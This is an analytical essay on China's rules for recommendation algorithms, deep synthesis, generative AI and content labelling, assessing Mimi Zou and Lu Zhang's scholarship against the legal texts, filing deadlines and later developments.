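# Mimi Zou on China's rules for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

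## Mimi Zou's writings and how China makes AI rules

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates the technology through separate rules, each for one kind of system or service, and three of these concern what algorithms show people online. The Recommendation Provisions, in force since March 2022, govern systems that select and order what users see, such as a video feed or a search ranking. The Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and deepfakes are the best-known example. The Generative AI Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to chatbots and other generators that companies offer to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the drafting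 of all three.

Mimi Zou is a legal scholar who has analysed these rules, chiefly with Lu Zhang of the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. They write mainly about the Generative AI Measures and discuss the two earlier rules more briefly, as background and as a source of parts that the drafters of the Measures reused.

### Zou's career and her work on the subject

Zou came to AI from Chinese contract and labour law. She earned her doctorate at Oxford in 2014, taught in Hong Kong, and held Oxford's first post in Chinese law from 2017 to 2020, according to her CV, Tenth Floor Chambers' *Mimi Zou*. She later held a chair in commercial law at Exeter (2022–2024) and headed the School of Private and Commercial Law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) from 2024 to 2026, when she joined the Sydney bar. Her UNSW publication list includes two books on Chinese contract law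 and many articles on migrant workers, workplace safety and ride-hailing drivers. From about 2019, she also wrote regularly about technology, including cryptocurrencies, blockchain and China's "smart courts".

Her first public treatment of China's AI rules was a talk on 1 June 2023, Oxford Martin School's *China's Deepfake Regulations* (2023). The Deep Synthesis Provisions had then been in force for less than five months, and the final Generative AI Measures were still six weeks away. The school's abstract lists the topics Zou would examine (the conflicting policy reasons behind the rules, their effects on different parties, and the difficulties of enforcement) but gives no conclusions. It is good evidence that she was working on the deepfake rules early, and under her own name alone, though little can be inferred from it about her views on them.

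The main text is a sixteen-page article by Zou and Zhang (2025), *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, in the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. It contains nearly all the arguments on this subject that can be attributed to Zou, all of them made jointly with Zhang. Zou and Zhang briefly describe the Recommendation Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions in their overview of Chinese policy. They later explain that the Generative AI Measures refer some providers to these older rules for algorithm filing and labelling. The journal accepted the article on 11 October 2024, so it covers only a draft of the Labelling Measures, China's detailed rules for marking AI-generated content.

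Zou's CV gives the co-author's name as "L Wang", but the journal and UNSW's list both give it as Lu Zhang, so the CV is almost certainly wrong.

Zou and Zhang also wrote a chapter, *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative AI* (2025), for *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*, which Zou co-edited. The chapter has nearly the same title as their article and appeared online in August 2025. Before then, Zou described it to CIBEL, a research centre at UNSW, as a study of the Generative AI Measures with recommendations on dividing liability and on "safe harbours", meaning conditional exemptions from liability. The article makes the same recommendations, and the chapter's summary repeats much of the article's abstract almost word for word. The chapter shows that Zou and Zhang held to their position but adds little independent support for it.

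### How Chinese rules rank

An AI rule's legal force in China depends on who issued it. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, sets out the ranking in its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Laws rank below the constitution. The Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and the President promulgates them. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three rounds of deliberation before the vote. Administrative regulations come next. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes these, and the Premier signs them. Departmental rules rank below both laws and administrative regulations. Ministries and other central bodies make them, and the head of the department signs them.

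Departmental rules rank below laws and State Council regulations, so each must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that basis, a department may not reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or expand its own powers. The State Council can alter or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate. When a matter falls to several departments, they can ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or write a rule jointly. The CAC and its partner ministries wrote all three AI rules jointly.

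Zou and Zhang nonetheless call these instruments "administrative regulations". In the formal Chinese sense, that is one rank too high, as the signatures show. The heads of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator signed the order that opens the official text of the Recommendation Provisions (CAC, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021), but the Premier did not. Three agency heads signed the order for the Deep Synthesis Provisions (CAC, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022). Article 2 of each text also gives way to any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise, as one would expect of a lower-ranking rule.

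A rule's title does not show its legal rank. The State Council's measures on internet information services, which both sets of provisions cite as part of their legal basis, are an administrative regulation, while the "Measures" on generative AI are a departmental rule. Legal databases and practitioners who sort by rank agree on the classification. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) is labeled "Departmental rule", and Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* lists the Generative AI Measures among departmental rules.

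The slip is common in English, where "administrative regulation" can mean any rule that an agency makes. The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* also uses the phrase for the Generative AI Measures. The slip does little damage to the article's reasoning, because Zou and Zhang want to contrast quick agency rules with slow legislation by the National People's Congress, and that contrast still holds. But the reader misses the tier in between and the limits on what a department may impose by itself. The article also correctly attributes the draft labelling rules of September 2024 to the CAC in one passage, but attributes them to the State Council in another.

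### The regulator behind the rules

The CAC is an unusual body to issue departmental rules. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, covers its history. It began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a sub-office within the State Council's information office, set up to clean up the internet and manage online news. In 2014 the office merged with the staff of a Communist Party leading group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, and the State Council gave it authority over online content. A reorganisation in 2018 placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee, as one institution with two nameplates, one for the Party and one for the state. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the 2021 laws on data security and personal information have widened its powers. It uses those powers with little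 explanation. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

Zou and Zhang describe the issuers of the Generative AI Measures as ministries and departments under the State Council, which leaves out a legal puzzle about the CAC. Until March 2023, the Legislation Law gave the power to make departmental rules to State Council bodies, and the CAC has not formally been one since 2018. It had published what it called departmental rules since 2017. But DigiChina pointed out that the personal information law uses the term "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes usually refer to departmental rules, and asked what the CAC's rules were if they were not departmental rules.

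The legislature has since narrowed the gap. NPC Observer's *Amendments to China's "Statutory Constitution" of Lawmaking* (2023) explains that other bodies may now issue departmental rules if national law gives them that role. Its example is the State Cryptography Administration, which, like the CAC, is a Party entity with a nominal state identity. The CAC probably qualifies too, given the three laws just mentioned. That would strengthen the legal basis for the Generative AI Measures, which came four months after the amendment. The two earlier rules predate the amendment, and their strongest legal basis is that ordinary ministries also signed them.

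### Standards, and rules issued by notice

Technical standards fall outside the ranking in the Legislation Law, but companies find much of the practical detail in them. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity, is the most important standards body for AI. The CAC has direct authority over it, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) notes, so the same regulator oversees both the legal text and the engineering detail that puts it into effect.

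Labelling shows how the two fit together. In August 2023 TC260 published a voluntary guideline on how to mark AI-generated content. Zou and Zhang argue that such guidelines let regulators test what industry will adopt before making anything compulsory, and they point to the drafts of September 2024 as the next step. After their article went to press, the authorities completed the sequence on 28 February 2025 by issuing a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). It has separate chapters on explicit labels, which people can perceive, and implicit labels, which only technical tools can read, with worked examples in its annexes. The standard is mandatory, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Other TC260 documents remain advisory.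 Its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose first version Zou and Zhang quote, reached version 3.0 in September 2026 and still only recommends measures, according to Morrison Foerster.

The legal rank of the Labelling Measures is less clear. Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule needs an order signed by the head of the department. The CAC and three partner agencies instead issued these measures under a numbered notice to local authorities, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). That makes them look like an ordinary regulatory document, one step below a departmental rule. Article 1 fits this reading because it cites all three earlier AI rules as the basis for the measures, in a list that ends with the words "departmental rules". On this reading, the binding duty to label comes from the older rules, and the Labelling Measures specify how to perform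 it.

### Vertical, horizontal and iterative regulation

Zou and Zhang describe China's method with terms taken from other writers. Vertical regulation means separate rules for particular technologies or uses. Horizontal regulation means one broad framework for AI in general, and their example is the European Union's AI Act. They acknowledge that the division is one of degree, since the EU had to add a special tier for general-purpose models once chatbots arrived. Practitioners use similar language. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* contrasts China's "problem-driven, iterative approach" with the single European statute, and adds the 2025 rules on facial recognition to the list of targeted measures.

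In iterative regulation, a regulator issues a narrow rule quickly, then revises, extends or replaces it as problems appear. Zou and Zhang borrow this idea from Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, and apply it mainly to the Generative AI Measures, whose full title includes the word "interim".

Regulators can work this way and still follow a plan. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called for some initial regulations by 2020, an initial body of AI law by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other departments issued a guiding opinion that set a goal of building a system for governing algorithms in about three years. The opinion is quoted in a commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A horizontal AI statute may still follow. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that AI legislation appears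 in the National People's Congress's work plans for 2025 and 2026, though no official draft has been published.

### Timeline

Writers date these rules differently because each was issued before it took effect. Zou and Zhang use the years of issue, 2021 for the Recommendation Provisions and 2022 for the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The abstract of Zou's Oxford talk gives January 2023 for the deep synthesis rules, when they took effect. The draft dates for the first two rules come from DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) and *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

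| Instrument | Draft for comment | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation Provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI Measures | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Labelling standard (GB 45438-2025) | September 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
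| Labelling Measures | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |

The CAC dated the Labelling Measures 7 March 2025 but put them on its website a week later, so some accounts give 14 March.

Zou and Zhang see the speed of making binding rules as an important advantage of vertical regulation. Their evidence is the Generative AI Measures, which went from draft to final text in about three months. The other rules took longer, with four months for the Recommendation Provisions, nearly six for the Labelling Measures and about ten for the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The claim still holds, because a national law can take several years, but the Generative AI Measures were the fastest of the four rather than typical. Companies had 33 days to adapt to them once they were final, compared with almost six months for the Labelling Measures.

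## The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the filing registry

The Recommendation Provisions came first in that timeline, and they cover more than their name suggests. They apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information to users. In the English translation, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 2 names five kinds of algorithm:

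- generation and synthesis, such as a program that makes images or text;
- personalised recommendation, such as a video feed;
- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics;
- search filtering;
- dispatching and decision-making, such as the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

The list ends with "and other such algorithmic technologies", so regulators can add to it. Because the list includes generation, the Provisions applied to some AI-generated content ten months before the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect. It also includes dispatching, so the Provisions cover food delivery and ride-hailing platforms, whose algorithms direct workers.

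### Duties to intervene in content

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the Provisions to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of its parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal the same month. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. Sheehan explains that the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a particular story, but Toutiao left that decision to software.

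The content duties put people back into decisions about what to recommend. Article 6 obliges providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to have a way for staff to intervene manually and to actively present approved content on front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 10 bars them from using illegal or harmful keywords as tags for a user's interests. Under Article 9, providers that find illegal information must stop it spreading, keep records and report it to the authorities. They must also label unmarked synthetic content before passing it on, a duty that later rules expanded.

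Article 14 bars companies from suppressing information, manipulating search rankings or controlling trending topics to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Together with Article 11, this means a platform must adjust its trending list to favour official values but may not adjust it for its own purposes.

Zou and Zhang see the Provisions as a way to control the algorithms that spread information, and the Provisions' text and history support this view. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China and signed the Provisions, described the same development in a December 2026 essay for a Party journal. Zhuang wrote that online governance had once dealt mainly with information and now extended to data, algorithms, large models and agents.

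Zou and Zhang are less exact about who has these duties. They refer to new obligations for "online news platforms", but Articles 6 and 11 apply to every provider of a recommendation service, including video apps and online shops. Only Article 13 deals specifically with news. It requires a licence for news services and bans generating fake news.

### What users can demand

Zou and Zhang also say the Provisions give users the right to turn off algorithmic recommendations, to delete tags, and to receive an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests. All three rights come from Article 17, but the right to turn off recommendations is weaker than their summary suggests. A provider must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. A company can therefore comply by showing everyone who opts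 out the same algorithmically ranked list of popular videos.

The right to an explanation applies only where an algorithm has a "major influence" on a user's rights and interests, and the Provisions do not define that threshold. Article 16 adds a more general duty to tell users that a recommendation algorithm is in use and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms.

Zou and Zhang's short summary omits other protections. Providers may not push content to children that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, or use algorithms to get them addicted (Article 18). They must take account of older people's needs (Article 19), and they may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices (Article 21). DigiChina's comparison of the two versions shows that the August 2021 draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final text does not.

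Users depend mainly on regulators to enforce these rights. They can complain to the provider or the authorities, but the Provisions create no claim for damages and refer to liability only "according to the law". For a breach of Article 17, regulators first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$15,000) and suspend "information updates", a halt to new content that would cost a large video platform far more than the fine.

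Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write their own standards. In November 2025, the Internet Society of China issued one on managing recommendation algorithms, which took effect a month later.

### How filing works

Sheehan considers the filing registry the most consequential feature of the first two rules. Only providers whose services have "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity" must file, and the Provisions do not define the phrase. Zou and Zhang say that such providers are typically the larger social media platforms. But the first batch of filings, which the CAC made public in August 2022, included search filters and apps that recommend parenting tips, according to Sheehan. The delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me also filed.

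Article 24 requires a provider to submit its name, the form of its service, the field in which it uses the algorithm, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it proposes to publish. The online form requires more. Screenshots that Sheehan found in the CAC's user manual show questions about whether the input data include biometric or identity information. Providers must also list the open-source and self-built datasets they used for training. The CAC publishes only a fraction of this, including a brief non-technical description of the algorithm, and keeps much of the rest private to protect trade secrets.

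Articles 24 and 25 set the deadlines:

| Event | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The service starts | The provider files | 10 working days |
| Filed information changes | The provider updates the filing | 10 working days |
| Authorities receive complete documents | They accept the filing, issue a number and publish it | 30 working days |
| Authorities receive incomplete documents | They refuse the filing and give reasons | 30 working days |
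| The service ends | The provider cancels the filing | 20 working days |

The deadline for updates is 10 working days, not 10 days as Zou and Zhang state. The correct figure appears in both DigiChina's translation and the text published by the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). The error is small, but a company relying on it would think it had several days fewer than it does.

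Once a provider has a filing number, it must display the number clearly on its website or app, with a link to the published information. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment from every provider that meets the test for filing, although Zou and Zhang say that providers must carry one out with the CAC "where relevant". The authorities can also run their own assessments and set a deadline for fixing any problems (Article 28). Providers must then supply technical help and data.

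Suppose a company launches a short-video app on a Monday. Its feed uses personalised recommendation, its trending page uses a ranking algorithm, and its search box uses search filtering. Because the app can spread opinions to a large audience, the company should expect to meet the test for filing. It has ten working days to file, which gives it until the Monday two weeks later if there are no public holidays. The authorities then have about six weeks to issue a filing number or refuse.

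Meanwhile the app is running, and the other duties apply from the first day. A user who keeps seeing basketball clips must be able to delete the "basketball" tag or opt out of personal targeting. Staff must be able to change the trending page by hand. If a later change to the feed makes the filed description out of date, the company has ten working days to update the filing.

### How later rules extended the registry

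If the same app adds a face-swapping filter, the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply too. Article 19 requires providers that meet the same test to file their algorithms, and to change or cancel those filings, under the Recommendation Provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. Article 19 also requires filings from "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology for someone else's service. Article 2 of the Recommendation Provisions already covered generation and synthesis, so including suppliers was probably the larger change. The August 2024 list alone added 487 algorithms.

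Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures requires chatbot providers that meet the test to file with the same registry. A second procedure has developed alongside it, although Zou and Zhang's account suggests a single registry with a growing membership. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call the result "dual filing". A generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with the provincial office, while a product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing. The video app would therefore start with the algorithm filing and need the generative AI filing when it added a chatbot.

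The most recent figures count only generative AI filings, so they do not show the size of the whole registry. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that call a model someone else has already filed. Digital Policy Alert gives totals of 796 and 481 for the end of February 2026. The CAC added 72 services and 49 applications in March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, which brings the totals to 868 and 530.

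On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. It shut down the old algorithm filing system on the same day, although Article 24 still refers to that system by name. Its notice gives convenience and more standardised procedures as the reasons, and announces no change to who must file or to the legal effect of filing.

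### Liability before or after harm

Zou and Zhang's main criticism of the registry, made in only a few sentences, is that the Recommendation Provisions created a filing system without laying out its next phase. They find it unclear whether registration is "a prerequisite for ex-ante liability or as a basis for ex-post liability", and would like a general AI law to settle the matter. They say the answer will shape how companies see the process and are affected by it, but they do not work out the consequences.

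The difference could be large for the video app. If filing is a condition for liability before harm, regulators can act against the company for a missing or defective filing alone. The company would then treat filing as a permit. It would delay the launch until it had a filing number, and might later argue that the regulator had accepted the algorithm.

If filing is a basis for liability after harm, the company can launch first. If its feed then pushes dangerous stunts at children and one of them is injured, for example, a regulator or court could compare the self-assessment with what the algorithm did. Including the risk in the report would show that the company knew about it, but leaving it out might look careless or false. Lawyers would therefore have good reason to review every sentence carefully before filing.

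The Provisions settle more of this than Zou and Zhang suggest. A provider files after its service has started, so filing is not a condition for launching. Under Article 31, regulators can still punish a failure to file without showing any harm, and under Article 33 they can cancel a filing that a company obtained with false documents. Article 25 gives incomplete documents as the only ground for refusal. On paper, then, filing is a duty to notify the regulator, with a modest penalty for failing to do so. The Provisions do not explain whether a filing protects a company after harm or counts as evidence against it. They also leave unclear whether a service may keep running after a refusal.

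Regulators have moved towards acting before harm occurs, at least for generative AI. Sheehan notes that China has long kept registers of everything from construction projects to published books, and that these were explicitly not licensing systems. The algorithm registry began the same way. But in 2023, regulators began to withhold acceptance from generative AI models until satisfied that they were safe, although the wording of the filing duty had not changed. That October, a standards body drafted tests for models to pass before registration. One required more than 90 percent of a model's answers on sensitive subjects to be acceptable.

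Zou and Zhang cite Sheehan's work but do not discuss this shift, which bears directly on their question. Other accounts match Sheehan's. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, which quotes WIRED, says a company must file before launching an AI tool and that the central CAC gives final approval. Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China* reports that companies that fail to comply with the deep synthesis rules also risk removal from Chinese app stores. For a large company, that threat matters much more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

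Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, also reports on a Supreme People's Court opinion about liability for harm involving software-based generative AI. Under the opinion, a provider is liable only if it was at fault. If courts follow this approach, a self-assessment report could become useful evidence of what the provider knew and what precautions it took. Filings would then have a role after harm occurs, without being the legal basis of liability. However, the opinion may not cover an ordinary video feed, because it concerns generative AI.

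My best reading of all this would be

 that an ordinary feed needs only a notification, while a chatbot needs something close to a licence.

### Workers managed by algorithm

Article 20 applies to platforms that use algorithms to dispatch work. They must protect workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays, and must improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, working time and rewards.

The provision protecting workers began with a magazine investigation. In September 2020 *Renwu* reported that delivery algorithms set times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic. Public anger followed, as Sheehan and Du (2022) describe in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders and to adopt a "moderate" one. A month later the CAC released its draft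 of the Recommendation Provisions, which already included the protection for workers. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* report was the reason.

The registry gave the public some information about how companies responded. Meituan says in its filing that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Ele.me describes ways for riders to ask for more time in difficult conditions. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling. Article 20 has no penalty of its own. Article 32 refers regulators to other laws and rules for breaches, so enforcement depends heavily on labour law, which often fits gig workers poorly.

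Zou and Zhang do not discuss Article 20, although labour law is Zou's original field. UNSW lists a separate 2025 article by Wang and Zou in *China: An International Journal*, "Platform Fissurisation and Regulatory Challenges in China's Gig Economy", which uses food delivery as its case study.

The central authorities have since asked platforms for more than Article 20 does, which gives workers no say in algorithm rules. On 26 April 2026 they published guidelines on new forms of employment, which cover 84 million people, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026). Under the guidelines, workers should have the right to know about algorithm rules, help make them and choose between them. Platforms should consult trade unions and worker representatives on pay, prices and estimated task times, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)*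 (2026). The guidelines also call for regular audits, safety assessments and strict algorithm filing.

The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the guidelines. They are a policy document, outside the hierarchy of laws, regulations and departmental rules, so regulators will need other instruments to penalise a platform that ignores them. The translation by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, shows that the text dates from 29 October 2025, six months before its publication. The guidelines set goals for 2027, including more standardised employment practices and Party organisations that reach all of these workers.

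Some local authorities had already started. On 30 October 2025 Shenzhen's municipal legislature told the city's cyberspace offices to guide and supervise companies when they write or revise platform algorithm rules. In Shanghai, riders' representatives, police and the local internet office took part in a 2025 reform of the algorithm at Taobao Instant Commerce, a delivery platform. City News Service reports that traffic violations and accidents involving riders have fallen since then, but gives no figures.

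## The 2023 rules on deep synthesis and the labelling of generated content

The Recommendation Provisions required companies to label synthetic content before passing it on, but did not describe the label. The Deep Synthesis Provisions put the duty to label mainly on the companies whose tools make the content.

### A neutral name for a wide category

Article 23, as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), lists many examples of deep synthesis. They include what most people would call deepfakes, such as face swapping and voice conversion, as well as question-and-answer dialogue, music generation, photo restoration and 3D reconstruction. The authorities issued the Provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rules already covered chatbots when the boom began.

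Zou and Zhang point out that the drafters avoided the "politically charged" word "deepfakes" and chose the more neutral technical term "deep synthesis". The choice also affected the rules' scope, though Zou and Zhang do not discuss this. "Deepfake" suggests deception, and a rule limited to deepfakes would probably not have covered tools that restore photos or generate music.

The legal definition mentions both deep learning and virtual reality, as do China's earlier general rules on online content, in force since March 2020. Article 23 of those rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), bars illegal activities that use "deep learning or virtual reality". Zou and Zhang's paraphrase of the 2022 definition mistakenly replaces "virtual reality" with "augmented reality".

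### Who has which duties

The Deep Synthesis Provisions distinguish three parties. A provider offers the service, a technical supporter supplies technology for it, and a user makes or spreads content with it.

Most duties fall on the provider. It must verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish (Article 9). It must review users' inputs and the service's outputs, using software or staff, and maintain a library of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content (Article 10). If it finds such content, it must deal with it, keep records, report it, and act against the user with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. When someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must also correct it (Article 11).

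Technical supporters share some of these duties. Like providers, they must protect training data and regularly review their algorithms. Both must also carry out or commission a security assessment of tools that edit faces or voices, or generate scenes that might involve national security or "the nation's image" (Article 15).

Under Article 14, the companies must prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and to obtain that person's separate consent. The user has to get the consent, and the article does not require anyone to check it. *How China's New Deepfake Rules Restrict Synthetic Media* (2023) simplifies this to a requirement that deepfakes have their subject's consent.

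Users may not make illegal content or fake news, and nobody may remove the labels. Article 22 refers regulators to other laws instead of setting fines itself, and calls for heavier penalties where the consequences are serious.

### Producers, platforms and "principal obligations"

Chinese internet law traditionally separates those who make content from those who transmit it. According to Zou and Zhang, a content producer is directly liable for an infringement, while a service provider is liable only if it knew or should have known about it. The 2020 content rules use similar categories. Article 41 defines a producer as an organisation or individual that makes, copies and releases content, and a platform as a company that provides services for transmitting it.

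Those rules are stricter on platforms than one would expect from the knowledge test. When a producer posts illegal content, Article 34 requires the platform to warn the producer or close the account. Regulators can also punish the platform for spreading such content, and the ban in Article 10 does not mention knowledge.

The idea of *zhuti zeren*, which Zou and Zhang translate as "principal obligations", is relevant here, but its meaning for online content is disputed. The phrase began in politics, where it described the responsibilities of Party organisations and government departments, and entered the law in 2014 through an amendment on workplace safety. Zou and Zhang report one scholar's view that the platform is ultimately responsible for any unlawful activity on it, and also the argument that this is a form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. They do not choose between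 these views, and conclude that the ambiguity makes the rules harder to enforce and to follow.

Article 7 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions gives providers the same kind of responsibility, which AGORA translates as "primary responsibility for information security". It requires them to set up systems including user registration, algorithm review, fraud prevention and emergency response. Articles 10 and 11 require providers to act once they discover a problem. This wording fits a duty to run a competent system better than it fits strict liability for every bad video, but it does not settle which standard applies, because the penalties come from other laws.

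Even the party that bears the responsibility can change. Zhang Xiaowen (2026) applied *zhuti zeren* to the people who post AI-generated videos in a state news site commentary, *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*.

Zou and Zhang argue that the Deep Synthesis Provisions keep the 2020 rules' division between content producers and platforms, because providers have duties similar to those of platforms under the earlier rules. The definitions support this argument more strongly than the evidence they cite. Article 23 describes users as those who use the service to make, copy, publish or transmit information, which is close to the 2020 definition of a content producer. On this reading, a person who uses a face-swapping service is the producer, and the company that provides it is the platform. The Generative AI Measures departed from this later in 2023 by treating the company as a producer too.

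### Which content needs a visible label

Article 16 requires providers to mark everything users make with their services, in a way that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label for services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". Providers of other deep synthesis services need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 bars everyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark.

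Zou and Zhang object that the Provisions do not define what could "lead to public confusion or misidentification", as they translate the phrase. They cite Yao and Li, who warn that a broad reading could affect everyday uses of generative AI. There is indeed no definition, but Zou and Zhang do not mention the list of services in the same article:

- chat and writing services that simulate a person;
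- voice synthesis, voice imitation and editing that significantly changes someone's identifying features;
- face generation, face swapping and the manipulation of faces or gestures;
- realistic immersive scenes;
- other services that "generate or significantly alter information content".

Under Article 17's list, face-swap apps and voice cloners clearly have to label their output. The maker of an obviously cartoonish avatar tool might still argue that its output fools nobody, since Article 17 can be read as requiring both a listed service and a risk of confusion. Later rules leave little room for that argument. The 2025 labelling standard describes the listed services as ones that may confuse the public, and adds text-to-image, music and video generators, though that part of the standard is informative and not binding.

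The last item on the list causes more difficulty because it covers nearly every generator and leaves the milder duty for light editing tools, without explaining where light editing ends. A program that restores a torn wedding photograph by generating the missing half of a face might well "significantly alter" it. Yao and Li's worry is therefore still reasonable, mainly because the list is open-ended.

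### From voluntary guideline to mandatory standard

Articles 16 and 17 do not specify label sizes or file formats. The TC260 guideline of August 2023 provided some of this detail for generative AI services. As Zou and Zhang describe it, companies could show a semi-transparent "AI-generated" notice in the interface or background. They could put a hidden mark in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content, for software to extract. The drafts of September 2024 proposed requiring both kinds of label and giving duties to the platforms that carry the content.

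The final text, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), keeps the structure that Zou and Zhang describe. Explicit labels follow the list in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and implicit labels follow Article 16. Two changes are visible:

- **App stores.** Under the draft, they had to verify that a service had enabled its labelling function before releasing the app, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*. Now they must ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. That is probably easier, since a store can review documents without testing the app.
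- **Services not offered to the public.** The draft exempted organisations that develop or use the technology without serving the public in China, as Conventus Law reported. The final text has no such sentence. The practical effect may be small, because the Labelling Measures apply only to online service providers that the three earlier rules already cover.

Zou and Zhang also write that users' obligations are limited to not destroying or tampering with labels. That matches Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions but not the draft they discuss. Norton Rose Fulbright's summary shows that the draft required users to declare AI-generated content when they uploaded it, and Article 10 of the final text keeps that duty.

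Article 9 lets users ask the provider for a copy without an explicit label, which can leave still more of the labelling to them. The provider may supply one after setting out the user's labelling duties in the service agreement, and must keep logs for at least six months.

A Beijing court has since given some weight in civil law to the user's duty to label AI-generated content. In March 2026 it ruled against a user who had posted AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency had sued over damage to its reputation. The court noted that the videos lacked an AI label and ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026).

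Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which contains the engineering detail. For example, an audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Implicit labels in metadata are compulsory, while digital watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself, are optional. Metadata is usually easier to remove than a watermark.

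Regulators have continued to add requirements. From 14 June 2026, short-video platforms had to refuse to distribute AI-generated videos that lacked a compulsory tag, according to Zhang Xiaowen. Since 1 September 2026, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas (serials with very short episodes) have had to put a notice in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). These rules fit Zou and Zhang's account of iterative regulation well.

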